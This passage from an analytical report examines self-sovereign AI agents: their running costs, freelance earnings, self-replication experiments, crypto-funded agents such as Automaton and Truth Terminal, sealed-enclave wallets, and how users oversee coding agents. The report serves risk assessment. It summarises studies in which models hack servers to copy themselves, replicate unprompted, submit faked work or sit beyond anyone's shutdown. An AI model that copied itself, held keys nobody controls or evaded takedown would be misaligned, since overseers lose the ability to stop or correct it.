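The definition excludes some worrying cases. If a wealthy admirer pays an AI's bills, the AI has a human sponsor and does not count as self-sovereign, but its original developer may still have no way to stop it. An agent can also be self-sovereign without choosing its own goals. The agents in the paper keep a goal that their developer set, such as making money or surviving, and change only how they pursue it. An agent launched for a harmless purpose could still drift into fraud or spam if it finds that these pay better.

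### Covering the costs

An agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue over some period at least equals its operating cost. In the paper's notation, with R for revenue,

E[R] ≥ C_inference + C_tools + C_cloud + C_transactions + C_retries

An AI running without its makers would need money to run its model, use outside tools and services, rent servers and storage, pay fees on cryptocurrency payments, and redo work that failed.

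Qu and colleagues cite MiniMax M2.5, a model whose developer reports that it costs about $1 an hour to run. At that price, an agent running around the clock costs $168 a week. They also cite a man who reported that his agent wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in one week, or less than ten cents a post. That income would leave $32 a week after operating costs, so the agent would lose money if tools, fees and failed attempts cost more than $4.57 a day.

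This is weak evidence that an agent can earn enough to cover its costs. The revenue figure comes from one person's account of one week, the cost figure comes from a different system, and the blogging platform could change its terms at any time. An agent that pays $1 also depends on a company that sells it answers and can close its account. Electricity alone for an eight-chip server costs about $1.50 an hour at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, so an agent that needs a server of that size and pays $1 must be sharing it with other customers. Having its own server would make the agent more independent but cost much more, although that server could also do the work of many agents at once.

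Stronger models can earn more but can also cost far more to run. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on a set of benchmarks. A week of nonstop work at that rate would cost about $5,900, or 35 times as much as the $1 agent. LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026) adds that the model is worth using only at its high-effort setting. These are Anthropic's retail prices, so someone running a similar model on their own chips would face different costs.

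### Earning from paid work

The best measure of what agents could earn is a benchmark that the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI introduced in October 2025. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes it as a set of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, from architecture to video animation, representing over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. An agent must complete each project from start to finish. The main result is the automation rate, the share of projects on which human judges find the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

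The best rate was 2.5% when the benchmark appeared. It had reached 16.1% by July 2026 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 464*) and was 41.3% in November, according to Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

The average project is worth about $583. Multiplying this by the automation rate gives roughly what an agent would earn per project attempted, if clients paid only for acceptable work and the projects it completed were of average value.

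| Date | Agent | Automation rate | Earnings per project attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | $15 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $37 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $48 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% | $94 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | $241 |

In the July tests, Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project and the other models up to $50, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. An agent that spends $150 on every project breaks even at an automation rate of about 26%. Fable 5's rate was well below that, so it would have lost money if it used its whole budget. Fable 5.2's rate is well above it, and the model would make about $91 per project if its costs were no higher.

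A real freelancer also has to find clients, outbid competitors and hold an account on the platform. The evaluators supplied the projects, along with a chip, software tools and 24 hours for each one. Agents are also poor judges of such work. 新智元 reports that when the Center for AI Safety tried AI judges, the judges overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D file. An agent that cannot recognize its own bad work will send it to clients and may soon lose them.

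Completing separate projects is also different from holding a job. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. But to support itself, an agent only has to make a profit in some narrow field, or some of the time, as Qu and colleagues point out. It could choose the kinds of project it does best, which would raise its success rate above the average for all 23 fields.

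In April 2026, Qu and colleagues cited the 2.5% result as evidence that agents struggled to earn a living. That evidence is now out of date. For the best models, the economic condition looks achievable in theory, but nobody has yet shown an agent meeting it for months without help.

### Copying faster than removal

To reach level 3, the agent's lineage must also satisfy a second condition:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

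The left side is the rate at which working copies appear, and the right side is the rate at which hosting companies, platforms or authorities remove them. If each copy produces an average of 0.5 new copies a week and the removal rate is 0.4 per copy per week, the number of copies tends to grow by about 10% a week. If the rates were swapped, it would tend to shrink by about 10% a week.

Even when the condition holds, a small lineage can die out through bad luck. In the standard mathematical model, where each copy multiplies or disappears independently, a lineage that starts with one copy dies out with probability 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 80%. With ten starting copies, the probability falls to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so a donor who pays for ten servers instead of one makes the lineage much more likely to last. Independence is a generous assumption, though, because the copies run the same model and share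 its weaknesses. A company that learns to recognise one copy may be able to remove many at once.

The two conditions also affect each other. Each new copy has to pay its own costs, and if all the copies offer the same service, they compete for the same customers. Qu and colleagues give no estimate of either rate, but they expect the first agents to copy themselves will be ones that make money for their developers. In one such design, all the copies share a wallet, and the developer can leave them unable to pay their costs by withdrawing the funds. In another, each copy keeps its own wallet and passes part of its surplus to the developer, who can't withdraw the rest.

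### Tests of self-replication

In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI capabilities and risks, published an analysis of what it called rogue replication. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) credits METR with defining agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Such an agent would have to obtain compute, copy its weights to new servers and adapt when people tried to stop it. METR was describing a possible future system, and no model at the time could complete every step.

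In April 2025, AISI's *RepliBench* divided the problem into 20 kinds of task and tested seven leading models on them. The tasks covered obtaining weights, obtaining money or compute, installing a copy on a new machine, and keeping access to it. On 15 of the 20, the best model had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. That is a lenient standard, because a model that succeeds on only 7% of attempts has about a 50% chance of meeting it. An agent working alone might not get ten attempts, particularly if a failed one costs money or gets its account closed.

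The models failed completely at a simulated identity check. AISI concluded that they would face significant barriers in the ordinary financial system "without human enablers". A donor is such an enabler, because they can open an account in their own name and remove the obstacle without making the model more capable. Testing an AI alone can therefore underestimate what it could do with one willing helper.

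According to AISI, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 kinds of task, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and compute and worst at installing copies and keeping access to them. The tasks were simplified versions of real ones, and AISI still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

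Air and colleagues then tested most of the process as a single task. They instructed agents to break into a server and install a working copy of an AI model on it. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the runs in which it did not refuse. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 16%, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in 81%. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5 succeeded in 0% and GPT-5.4 in 33%. These agents were copying an open model's weights because they had no access to their own. But Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model, copied itself in 33% of runs while using a single chip.

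In another experiment, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, and the copies continued to Finland and then India, with no further human involvement. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes. A larger Qwen model was less dependable in repeated tests of this kind, succeeding in 19% of runs on the first machine, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. That implies about a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding on all three machines without a failed attempt, although a copy that fails can try again.

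The researchers deliberately made this easy. Each server had a known type of flaw and no further defences, and was already suitable for running the model. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, and counting those as failures lowers its success rate from 33% to 15%. Above all, nobody was trying to find and remove the copies, so the experiment shows that new copies can appear, but not whether they would appear faster than people could remove them.

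*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated the evidence on autonomous replication "Speculative" because the two studies it assessed pointed in opposite directions. It appeared in October 2026 but covers only models available up to mid-2025, before the sharpest rise in the scores. The newer results justify more confidence that models can copy themselves onto undefended machines, but real, defended networks remain a much harder test.

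Developers have meanwhile given replication less weight in their policies. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic originally listed it among the capabilities that would trigger stronger safeguards, then downgraded it in 2024 and dropped it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved replication to a category that no longer delays a model's release.

Air and colleagues cite a study in which over half the models tested tried to replicate without instructions when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster of computers. In the simulations of *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents that needed energy to keep operating began to produce goods, trade and support one another without any economic instructions. Such behaviour matters most for an AI that breaks free by itself, because a donor who wants the AI to spread can tell it to.

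### Reliability over months

An agent with money and servers can still fail if nobody corrects its mistakes. Qu and colleagues note that agents build on their own earlier output, so a small error near the start can spoil everything that follows. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each day of making a fatal mistake, such as losing access to its wallet or getting banned from the platform where it earns money. Its chance of lasting a year is 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 2.5%. With a daily risk of 0.1%, it is about 69%.

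In May 2026 AISI cited results implying that the length of software tasks models can complete had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. If that pace held, it would take eight doublings, or just under three years, for models to go from tasks that take a person one working day to tasks that take about a working year. Running a business may take longer to master than software, because an agent can test its code at once but may wait weeks to learn that a customer is unhappy. The agent also has to adapt as prices and rules change, and Qu and colleagues say that agents that modify themselves often get worse at things they could already do.

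Copies can partly make up for this weakness. If one agent in a lineage fails, the others carry on, and any of them with enough money can replace it. But if they all use the same bad strategy, they may fail together.

### Surviving and becoming powerful

An AI that can keep itself running is not necessarily dangerous. Peter Barnett writes that some self-replicating systems might spread widely while remaining far from able to cause large-scale harm. AISI gives a range of outcomes, from something like a very malignant spam bot to costly cyberattacks. An AI needs perhaps one server, 10 kilowatts and a few hundred to a few thousand dollars a week to keep running, but it would normally need far more to threaten a country.

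Suppose such an agent wanted to train a leading model, using the lower figure of 10,000 chips. At $2 an hour per chip, renting them would cost about $3.4 million a week. If each freelance project made a profit of $91, the agent and its copies would have to attempt about 37,000 projects a week to cover that cost. That many projects would be hard to find and harder to do unnoticed, and the extra supply of work would push prices down. An AI could therefore plausibly survive through honest work, but it would gain power slowly that way.

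Crime could bring in more money, and an AI that broke into other people's servers wouldn't have to pay for that compute. The compute it needs is also falling. Peter Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a task that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 170 to 3,300 in a year. He adds that a model able to automate AI research could speed up this progress just by running, without a large training cluster. Developers with far more chips would benefit from the same improvements, so an independent AI could become more dangerous and still fall further behind them.

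Qu and colleagues argue that even a few self-sovereign agents could matter a great deal, as early malware and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) did. Their argument is a good reason to expect fraud and disruption, but it does not show that such agents could overpower a state. A private donor with one server makes fraud and disruption more likely, but a donor in charge of a company or an army could let the AI skip slowly accumulating money and chips.

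## Have people already set AI agents loose with their own money and servers?

Since 2024, several people have given AI agents their own money, and some have also let them rent servers and pay for copies of themselves. Almost all of these people work with cryptocurrency, because a program can open a cryptocurrency account without registering or proving an identity, whereas a bank has to know who its customer is. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the academic consortium IC3, lists this among the features that make the technology relevant to AI, along with the fact that nobody can reverse a payment.

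Anyone who knows a wallet's private key, a long secret number, can spend the money in it, so an agent has its own money only if nobody else has the key. Whether anyone can stop the agent depends mostly on who runs the computers it needs.

### Truth Terminal and Spore.fun

In 2024 Andy Ayrey, a developer in New Zealand, set up a language model to post on the social network X under the name Truth Terminal. That summer the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. In October a stranger created a joke cryptocurrency, Goatseus Maximus, based on a mock religion that the model kept writing about. Truth Terminal promoted the coin, and fans sent some of it to the bot's wallet. The price rose quickly, leaving the wallet worth more than $1 million on paper.

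Ayrey could have ended this at any point, because he controlled the wallet and reviewed the posts. The money was Truth Terminal's only because he treated it that way. The case is poor evidence of what an AI can earn, since the income came from a speculative craze that few other agents could repeat. It is better evidence of how easily an AI can attract a donor. Andreessen's gift would cover nearly six years of running an agent that costs $1 an hour, even if the agent earned nothing.

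Spore.fun, also launched in 2024, has agents that hold their own wallets and social-media accounts, launch cryptocurrencies to cover their costs, and breed successor agents, according to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026). The paper cites an observational study of the system in which some agents survived market pressure and others died out. The agents also exploited quirks of the platforms they used, and their descendants came to behave differently from one another. Some drifted apart in ideology just from exposure to social media.

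An agent that supports itself by selling a new coin depends on speculators rather than customers who need its work, since the buyers are mostly betting that someone else will pay more for the coin later. The sales still bring in real money, and on Spore.fun that money goes to wallets whose keys no human can access.

### Keys that nobody holds

Spore.fun runs on a network secured by trusted execution environments, or enclaves. An enclave is a sealed area of a processor that protects a program from everything else on the machine and from the machine's owner. An agent that starts inside one can generate its private key there, and the chip encrypts the key so that nobody outside can read it. The chip can also issue a signed certificate that identifies the program it is running. Outsiders can use the certificate to check that the program has no hidden way for its creator to get the key.

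Sealing the key commits the creator to the grant. Someone who gives an agent an ordinary wallet can keep a copy of the key and take the money back. If the key is sealed, the creator cannot recover the money or sign in as the agent, and can change its instructions only if the program allows it. The certificate lets the creator prove this to strangers, which is a large part of the appeal, because people who follow or trade with the agent no longer have to wonder whether a person is secretly controlling it.

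A creator can also make the commitment temporary. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an agent called tee_hee_he, whose passwords for X and for its Ethereum wallet existed only inside an Intel enclave. No developer could act as the agent during the run, but a timed release let people recover the accounts afterwards.

Researchers with physical access to a machine have extracted secrets from some enclaves. Allen and colleagues distinguish three things that a trusted computer may offer: confidentiality (nobody can see inside), integrity (nobody can tamper with the program) and availability (it keeps running). An enclave is good at the first two, but the company that owns the server can still unplug it. A creator who also controls the server can therefore stop a sealed agent, but if the enclave holds the only copy of the wallet's key, nobody can recover the money afterward.

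### Conway and Automaton

On 17 February 2026, Sigil Wen, a self-taught developer in his twenties, announced that he had built the first AI able to earn its own living, improve itself and replicate without a human. He called the program Automaton, and his company, Conway Research, published the code for anyone to use.

According to Conway Research's *Automaton* documentation, a person starts the program and writes a "genesis prompt", the agent's first instruction. The program creates an Ethereum wallet and signs itself up for Conway Cloud, which rents out servers and sells access to commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The agent pays in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar. It then plans and acts in a continuous loop.

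The agent's account balance determines how it runs. With plenty of credit, it uses a leading model. When credit runs low, it switches to a cheaper model and drops inessential tasks, and when credit is nearly gone, it looks for any source of revenue. At zero it stops. An automaton that does well can rent another server, put money in a new wallet, write a genesis prompt for the copy and start it. It can also rewrite its own code while running, except for some protected files.

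Christopher (2026) points out in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* that most of these parts already existed. Wen's contribution was to combine them in an agent that must earn enough to keep running. This makes survival the agent's goal, rather than any particular task. Christopher finds this somewhat concerning because AI models have taken steps to avoid being turned off.

Wen did include three laws in one of the protected files, and every copy inherits them. The first forbids harm, fraud and unauthorised access to other systems, even if the agent must die to comply. The second requires the agent to earn its living honestly, and the third forbids deception. The laws are instructions to a language model, so they work only as far as the model obeys them. Anyone who downloads the code can also delete them before starting an agent.

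Competition between agents also makes the laws harder to rely on. Conway Research says selection pressure determines which lineages survive. If agents that bend the rules earn more, they can afford more copies of themselves, and the honest ones may run out of money. Nobody has shown this happening with automatons, but the incentive conflicts with the first law.

Automaton removed the need for a person to approve each purchase, but several parties could still stop an automaton. Someone who ran it on their own computer could end the program, Conway could close its server, and the companies that supplied the models could cut off access. Its creator also had the right to inspect every change it made to itself.

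Two days after the announcement, Wen said in an interview that thousands of automatons were already running. According to the summary in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), he was loading $1,000 of server credit at a time, agents were using it up within minutes, and he had reached the limit on his personal credit cards. These are Wen's own figures. If they are right, demand for free servers was high, but the automatons were not yet covering their own costs, because Wen was paying for them. Blockworks' *Thursday links* reported that his own agent's wallet held 42.17 USDC, a dollar stablecoin. That would run an agent costing $1 an hour for less than two days.

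凤凰网's *华人00后做“本地Muse”，被硅谷AI圈疯抢，a16z和Anthropic都投了* (2026) reports that by October 2026 Conway Research was promoting a more conventional product, a personal assistant called Underdog that runs entirely on the user's own device and was open only to invited testers. Its backers included an investment group linked to Anthropic and the venture capital firm a16z, which Andreessen co-founded. It is unclear how many automatons are still running, if any. The company's new product would not stop them all, since the automatons' code is public and other developers have copied it.

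### What the agents earned

The few published accounts of such agents describe a lot of spending and hardly any income. In *An AI Agent Spent $39 and Earned $0*, the developer vmxd examined a project whose description closely matches Automaton's. One user's agent completed 276 goals in 14 days, spent $39.26 on running its model and earned nothing. It had no customers, so it listed people it might sell to and wrote proposals nobody had asked for, under goals such as "Create live proposal batch #265". vmxd thought the project was well engineered but had solved only the easier half of the problem, which was spending money. Software can make a payment by calling a function, but to earn one it needs a customer, a reputation and something worth buying.

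*79 days 2370 spent 50 earned*, a post on the blog samiopenlife, gives more detailed accounts for another agent, Sami, which cost $30 a day to run and earned about 2% of what it spent. One freelance platform rejected every bid Sami made, and another listed it as available, but no jobs came. All five of its sources of income had failed within 40 days.

Enterprise DNA's news item *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* gives a happier account of what seems to be the same agent. It says that a Japanese project gave six agents $600 each and left them alone. Five ran out of money, while the sixth, Sami, survived by freelancing. The two accounts are hard to reconcile if they describe the same agent. At $30 a day, $600 lasts 20 days, and even with the $50 the agent earned, about $1,720 of its spending is unexplained. The most likely explanation is that somebody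 kept paying, so survival alone is weak evidence that an agent supports itself.

Another agent, Fortune Cat, had been running on Conway Cloud for more than 230 hours and had about $7.61 of credit left, according to *Surviving as an AI Agent*, a post written in its name.

A program needs very little intelligence to rent servers and copy itself. Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026) demonstrate this in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* with EternalSeedBox, a program that follows fixed rules and contains no language model. Each copy occupies a rented server, shares freely licensed videos and holds a bitcoin wallet. Every 12 hours, its rules determine whether it extends its lease, pays for a new copy, or sends its remaining money to the richest copy it can find before its own lease runs out.

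The rule for copying depends on a number *c*, called caution, which starts at 0.5 and changes slightly with each generation. After paying for a new copy, the parent must still be able to afford at least

T = 60 × (1 + c) days

of server time. At the starting value this is 90 days. A more cautious copy, with *c* at 0.9, has to keep 114 days in reserve, and the least cautious, at 0.35, only 81.

Dogariu and Pouwelse tested the program on replicas of the bitcoin network and of a real server market. With €10,000 and no income, the fleet grew to 33 servers and ran out of money by day 153. With simulated income, it kept between 40 and 80 servers running over 510 days, during which 268 copies started and 190 died. The less cautious lineages multiplied faster when income was high, and the cautious ones did no better when income paused, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Selection therefore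 favoured recklessness with money. This partly supports the worry about Automaton's laws, although keeping a small reserve is very different from committing fraud.

The experiment assumed an income, which the real agents lacked. It suggests that if an AI finds a dependable way to earn money, the software for turning that money into more copies of itself will not be the obstacle.

### The builders' case and its critics

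For *Trustless Autonomy* (2025), Botao Amber Hu, Yuhan Liu and Helena Rong interviewed experts, founders and developers about why they work with these agents. A central attraction is that users need not trust whoever would otherwise control the AI. A company can change or withdraw an AI service whenever it likes, but it is not supposed to be able to do this to an agent on sealed hardware. The study also points out that language models still make things up, and that a design that stops people from tampering with an agent can also stop them from correcting it. Because the interviewees already worked with such agents, the study helps explain why builders are interested, but it cannot show how many other people would want to do the same.

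Wen's argument is more about usefulness. He thinks AI models are already intelligent enough to do far more than they do, and that the need for human permission holds them back. A model that can write software still cannot buy a $5 server, because login pages and payment forms are designed for human customers. Wen expects that most self-supporting agents will fail and a few will do extremely well, as with startups. He predicts that agents will eventually outnumber people and that machines will employ humans as contractors.

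He also presents his project as a contribution to safety. Agents could waste their users' money or flood websites with junk to earn advertising revenue, and he wants people to see such problems early and in public instead of having companies develop autonomous AI in private. This argument has some merit. We know about the 14-day run that earned nothing because a user posted the results publicly, and a company might have kept a failure like that to itself.

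But publishing the code does not reveal what the agents do with it. Wen was vague about which ways of making money worked, saying that a successful agent would keep its method secret, as a human trader would. Under Automaton's third law, agents must also guard their reasoning and strategy against manipulation. Outsiders are thus least likely to learn about the agents that most need watching, those that have found a way to pay for more copies. Publishing the code also lets more people start such an agent recklessly.

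Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, replied to Wen within two days. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* reproduces the start of his post, in which he objects to "lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs". He means that the longer an AI acts before a person reviews the results, the further it can stray from what people want. For now, he wrote, the result is "slop" that solves nobody's problems, and that description fits proposal batch #265. Once AI becomes powerful enough to be dangerous, he expects the same distance to raise the risk of an irreversible outcome that is bad for humans.

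Buterin also questioned whether these agents were as independent as their makers suggested. According to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate*, he argued that many supposedly autonomous agents rely on models that a few central companies train and host. This is in tension with his first objection. If those companies can switch the agents off, today's agents are less dangerous than he fears, and the danger will come when their builders switch to models that nobody can withdraw. COAI Research's *Position* discusses a slower danger, treating Automaton as a step towards the gradual disempowerment of humans.

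The developer Nader Dabit defended the project on different grounds, Christopher reports, arguing that much of the progress in cryptocurrency came from people who released something odd before anyone understood why it mattered. Christopher would like to see more such experiments, but in controlled settings. People could still learn most of the same things from them, though this would not satisfy builders who want their agents to be free of control.

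### Who can still switch them off?

In their survey's chapter on misconceptions, Allen and colleagues include the idea that a wallet makes an AI agent independent. A wallet lets an agent hold and spend money, but its operators can still shut down the servers it runs on. Allen and colleagues also warn that combining AI agents with decentralised technology could produce agents nobody can stop, and they call for research into which of these threats are realistic. The two points are compatible because an agent becomes hard to stop when its model and memory, as well as its money, are somewhere that no single operator controls.

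Hu and Fangting think that AI agents are already close to running on their own money and servers. A blockchain, the shared record on which cryptocurrencies run, exists on thousands of computers, so no single company can shut it down. In 2016, stopping The DAO, a faulty program on the Ethereum blockchain, required a disputed change to the whole network. Hu and Fangting argue that an agent running on such a system can't be permanently shut down. It stops only if it runs out of money, and anyone can restart it by sending it more, even decades later.

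An agent could therefore keep running after its owner died or lost the key, or after the members of the online group that owned it drifted away. Nothing on the blockchain would show that this had happened. The agent would go on trading and hiring, with nobody checking whether it still did what its owner had wanted. Hu and Fangting call such agents feral, after domestic animals that establish themselves in the wild, and note that feral cats do harm because they are healthy and hunt well, not because anything is wrong with them.

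To explore what could be done, Hu and Fangting wrote a fictional technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir, then looked for ways to defeat it. Thieves could bribe witnesses to certify that a living owner had died, and an heir might have a reason to murder the owner. Tighter identity checks would prevent some of this, but an agent could hire people to pass the checks on its behalf, invent a human heir and so inherit itself. They thought that making the agent a legal person would only make its independence official. The exercise is speculation, and they devised both the standard and the attacks with the help of language models. It does show that any rule relying on a human owner is only as strong as the check that the owner is human.

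Their claim that agents cannot die is too strong for the agents that exist today. The blockchain stores the wallet, but a large language model runs on chips that someone has to own, power and repair. If the server's lease ends and nobody has saved the agent's memory, sending money to its wallet will not bring it back. EternalSeedBox also depends on a shared code repository. Every copy checks it once a minute and installs whatever is new, so whoever controls the repository can alter or stop every copy with one update. Dogariu and Pouwelse mention work on a system in which the community would vote on updates, so that no one person would have that control.

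Networks that rent out computing power from many independent owners could make the claim truer. Suppose an agent can try 20 hosts, each with a 90% chance of refusing it. If the hosts decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A shared blocklist would lower that chance, because the hosts would then refuse the same agents.

### Willing donors and struggling agents

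Some AI agents advertised as autonomous probably are not. The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence* reports on a separate IC3 study, which surveyed more than 1,900 projects that combine AI agents with cryptocurrency. Most of the platforms showed no clear evidence that an AI was trading by itself, even though their coins had a combined value of more than $3 billion. Holders of the coins lost a total of $191.7 million, while the top 1% took 81.4% of the gains. The lack of clear evidence does not prove that people were making the trades, but founders whose coins sell better when an agent seems autonomous have an obvious reason to exaggerate its autonomy. The number of agents advertised as independent is therefore a poor guide to how many actually operate independently.

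There is much better evidence that people are willing to give AI agents money and servers. Andreessen gave $50,000 to a chatbot he found online, Wen ran up credit-card debt to house other people's agents, and the builders of sealed agents deliberately gave up the power to take the money back. None of them had to be desperate or malicious to do this, but they were all giving away sums they could afford to lose, to agents that seemed harmless. Their behaviour makes it very likely that someone will give a more capable agent a wallet and a server. It is much weaker evidence that anyone would give one a data centre or control of a large company.

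The agents have mostly been poor at supporting themselves. Truth Terminal and Spore.fun depended on speculators, and the agents with published accounts relied on what people gave them. But these results come from particular models, and Automaton is not tied to any one model. Wen says that automatons check for new versions of their software and upgrade their own models. An agent that failed to find any customers in early 2026 could be restarted with a much stronger model, using the same wallet and code.

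## How much freedom do users and developers give AI agents in ordinary work?

Many people now let AI agents work on their computers and in their accounts, though few will ever give an AI its own wallet. The freedom they grant is usually permission to run a command, change a file or send a message without asking first. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which can see how people use Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic also sells Claude Code and benefits from greater use, so its interpretations need more caution than its counts.

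### What users let through

At the beginning of 2026, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions. The study covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before its publication in mid-February had averaged about five a day. These users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start, so experience may explain only part of the difference.

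Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from the user's instruction until the agent stops. Anthropic thinks that as people gain experience, they move from checking every action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, was more skeptical, noting that experienced users do not intervene much more often. The reasons for interrupting suggest that most of this supervision is about getting the work right. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of those corrections may have prevented damage, but stopping something dangerous is not among the common reasons.

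The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was steady and did not jump when Anthropic released a new model, which suggests that people were giving existing models more freedom as well as using better ones.

Anthropic also had Claude rate nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% looked irreversible. These averages are reassuring, but 0.8% is still about 8,000 actions. People also seemed to be involved less often on complex tasks (67%), where mistakes are probably harder to spot, than on the simplest ones (87%), though Anthropic could not see whether anyone reviewed the results later.

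Users keep more control over what an agent does than over how it does it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made roughly 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. This is a sensible way to use a skilled assistant, but it lets the agent choose its methods, and the problem in the most serious incidents of 2026 was the methods agents used.

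### When a program does the approving

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests they see but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, because most requests are for safe, routine commands. But the rejected plans show that users do object when they are paying attention, so the figures suggest that human approval of individual requests is a weak safeguard.

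Many users had also stopped the requests from appearing. In a quarter of interactive sessions, the user started with permission checks switched off. About 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told the program not to ask again about a type of command, and about half had written standing rules that allowed certain commands. Many of those rules covered programs that can run almost any code, so they in effect gave general permission.

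To find out how well people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

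The testers caught only six commands that the automated check missed, so using both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. However, the testers were working in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage anything they cared about. Someone working on their own company's database might read more carefully, or might have clicked through so many requests that they no longer read them.

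Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with human approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose which mode to work in and because it covers only flagged sessions. Different flagging rates could reverse the result. For example, if the safety systems flagged 1% of sessions with human approval and 3% of those with the automated check, serious harm would occur in about 6.3 of every 10,000 sessions with human approval and 7.2 of every 10,000 with the automated check.

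Anthropic used these findings to justify replacing human approval as the default. Since 14 August, new sessions for individual and team subscribers have started in "auto mode", in which the automated check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. In October the company said most of its Claude apps would follow. Users can still choose another setting, but those who keep the default now give the agent more freedom than before.

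In the experiment, human testers let through nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as the automated check did. If real users behave like the testers, this is a strong argument for auto mode, because an agent using it would have to attempt about eight times as many dangerous commands before more got through. But everyone in auto mode relies on the same check, so anyone who finds a weakness in it can exploit it against all of them, whereas inattentive people make different mistakes. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for safety, attacked the check with synthetic examples, and the check missed 7% of them even after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

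The company also has commercial reasons to want fewer interruptions. It reports that business customers using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, and that the mode makes it practical to leave a model working for hours.

### Agents with email and payment accounts

Programmers can often undo an agent's mistakes because they keep earlier versions of their files, but consumer agents do things that are harder to reverse. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through whatever accounts the user connects. OpenAI launched them for its higher-paying customers in September 2026 and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* reports that more than 10 million people in the United States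 and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, Meta's competing agent, within a month and a half.

Irreversible actions, which included sending an email to a customer, were rare in Anthropic's sample of agent actions. But they make up much of the work of an agent that handles someone's correspondence and shopping. We can't tell from the number of accounts how many people have connected a payment card, or how many let the agent buy things without asking.

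Each user gives such an agent little, but the grants add up because one company runs all the agents. If one Muse user in a thousand connected a card with a $1,000 limit, agents running on Meta's models could together spend $10 million. Ordinarily they would spend it on thousands of unrelated errands, but a fault in the model, or an attack that worked on all the agents at once, could affect a large part of that sum.

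### Inside the AI companies

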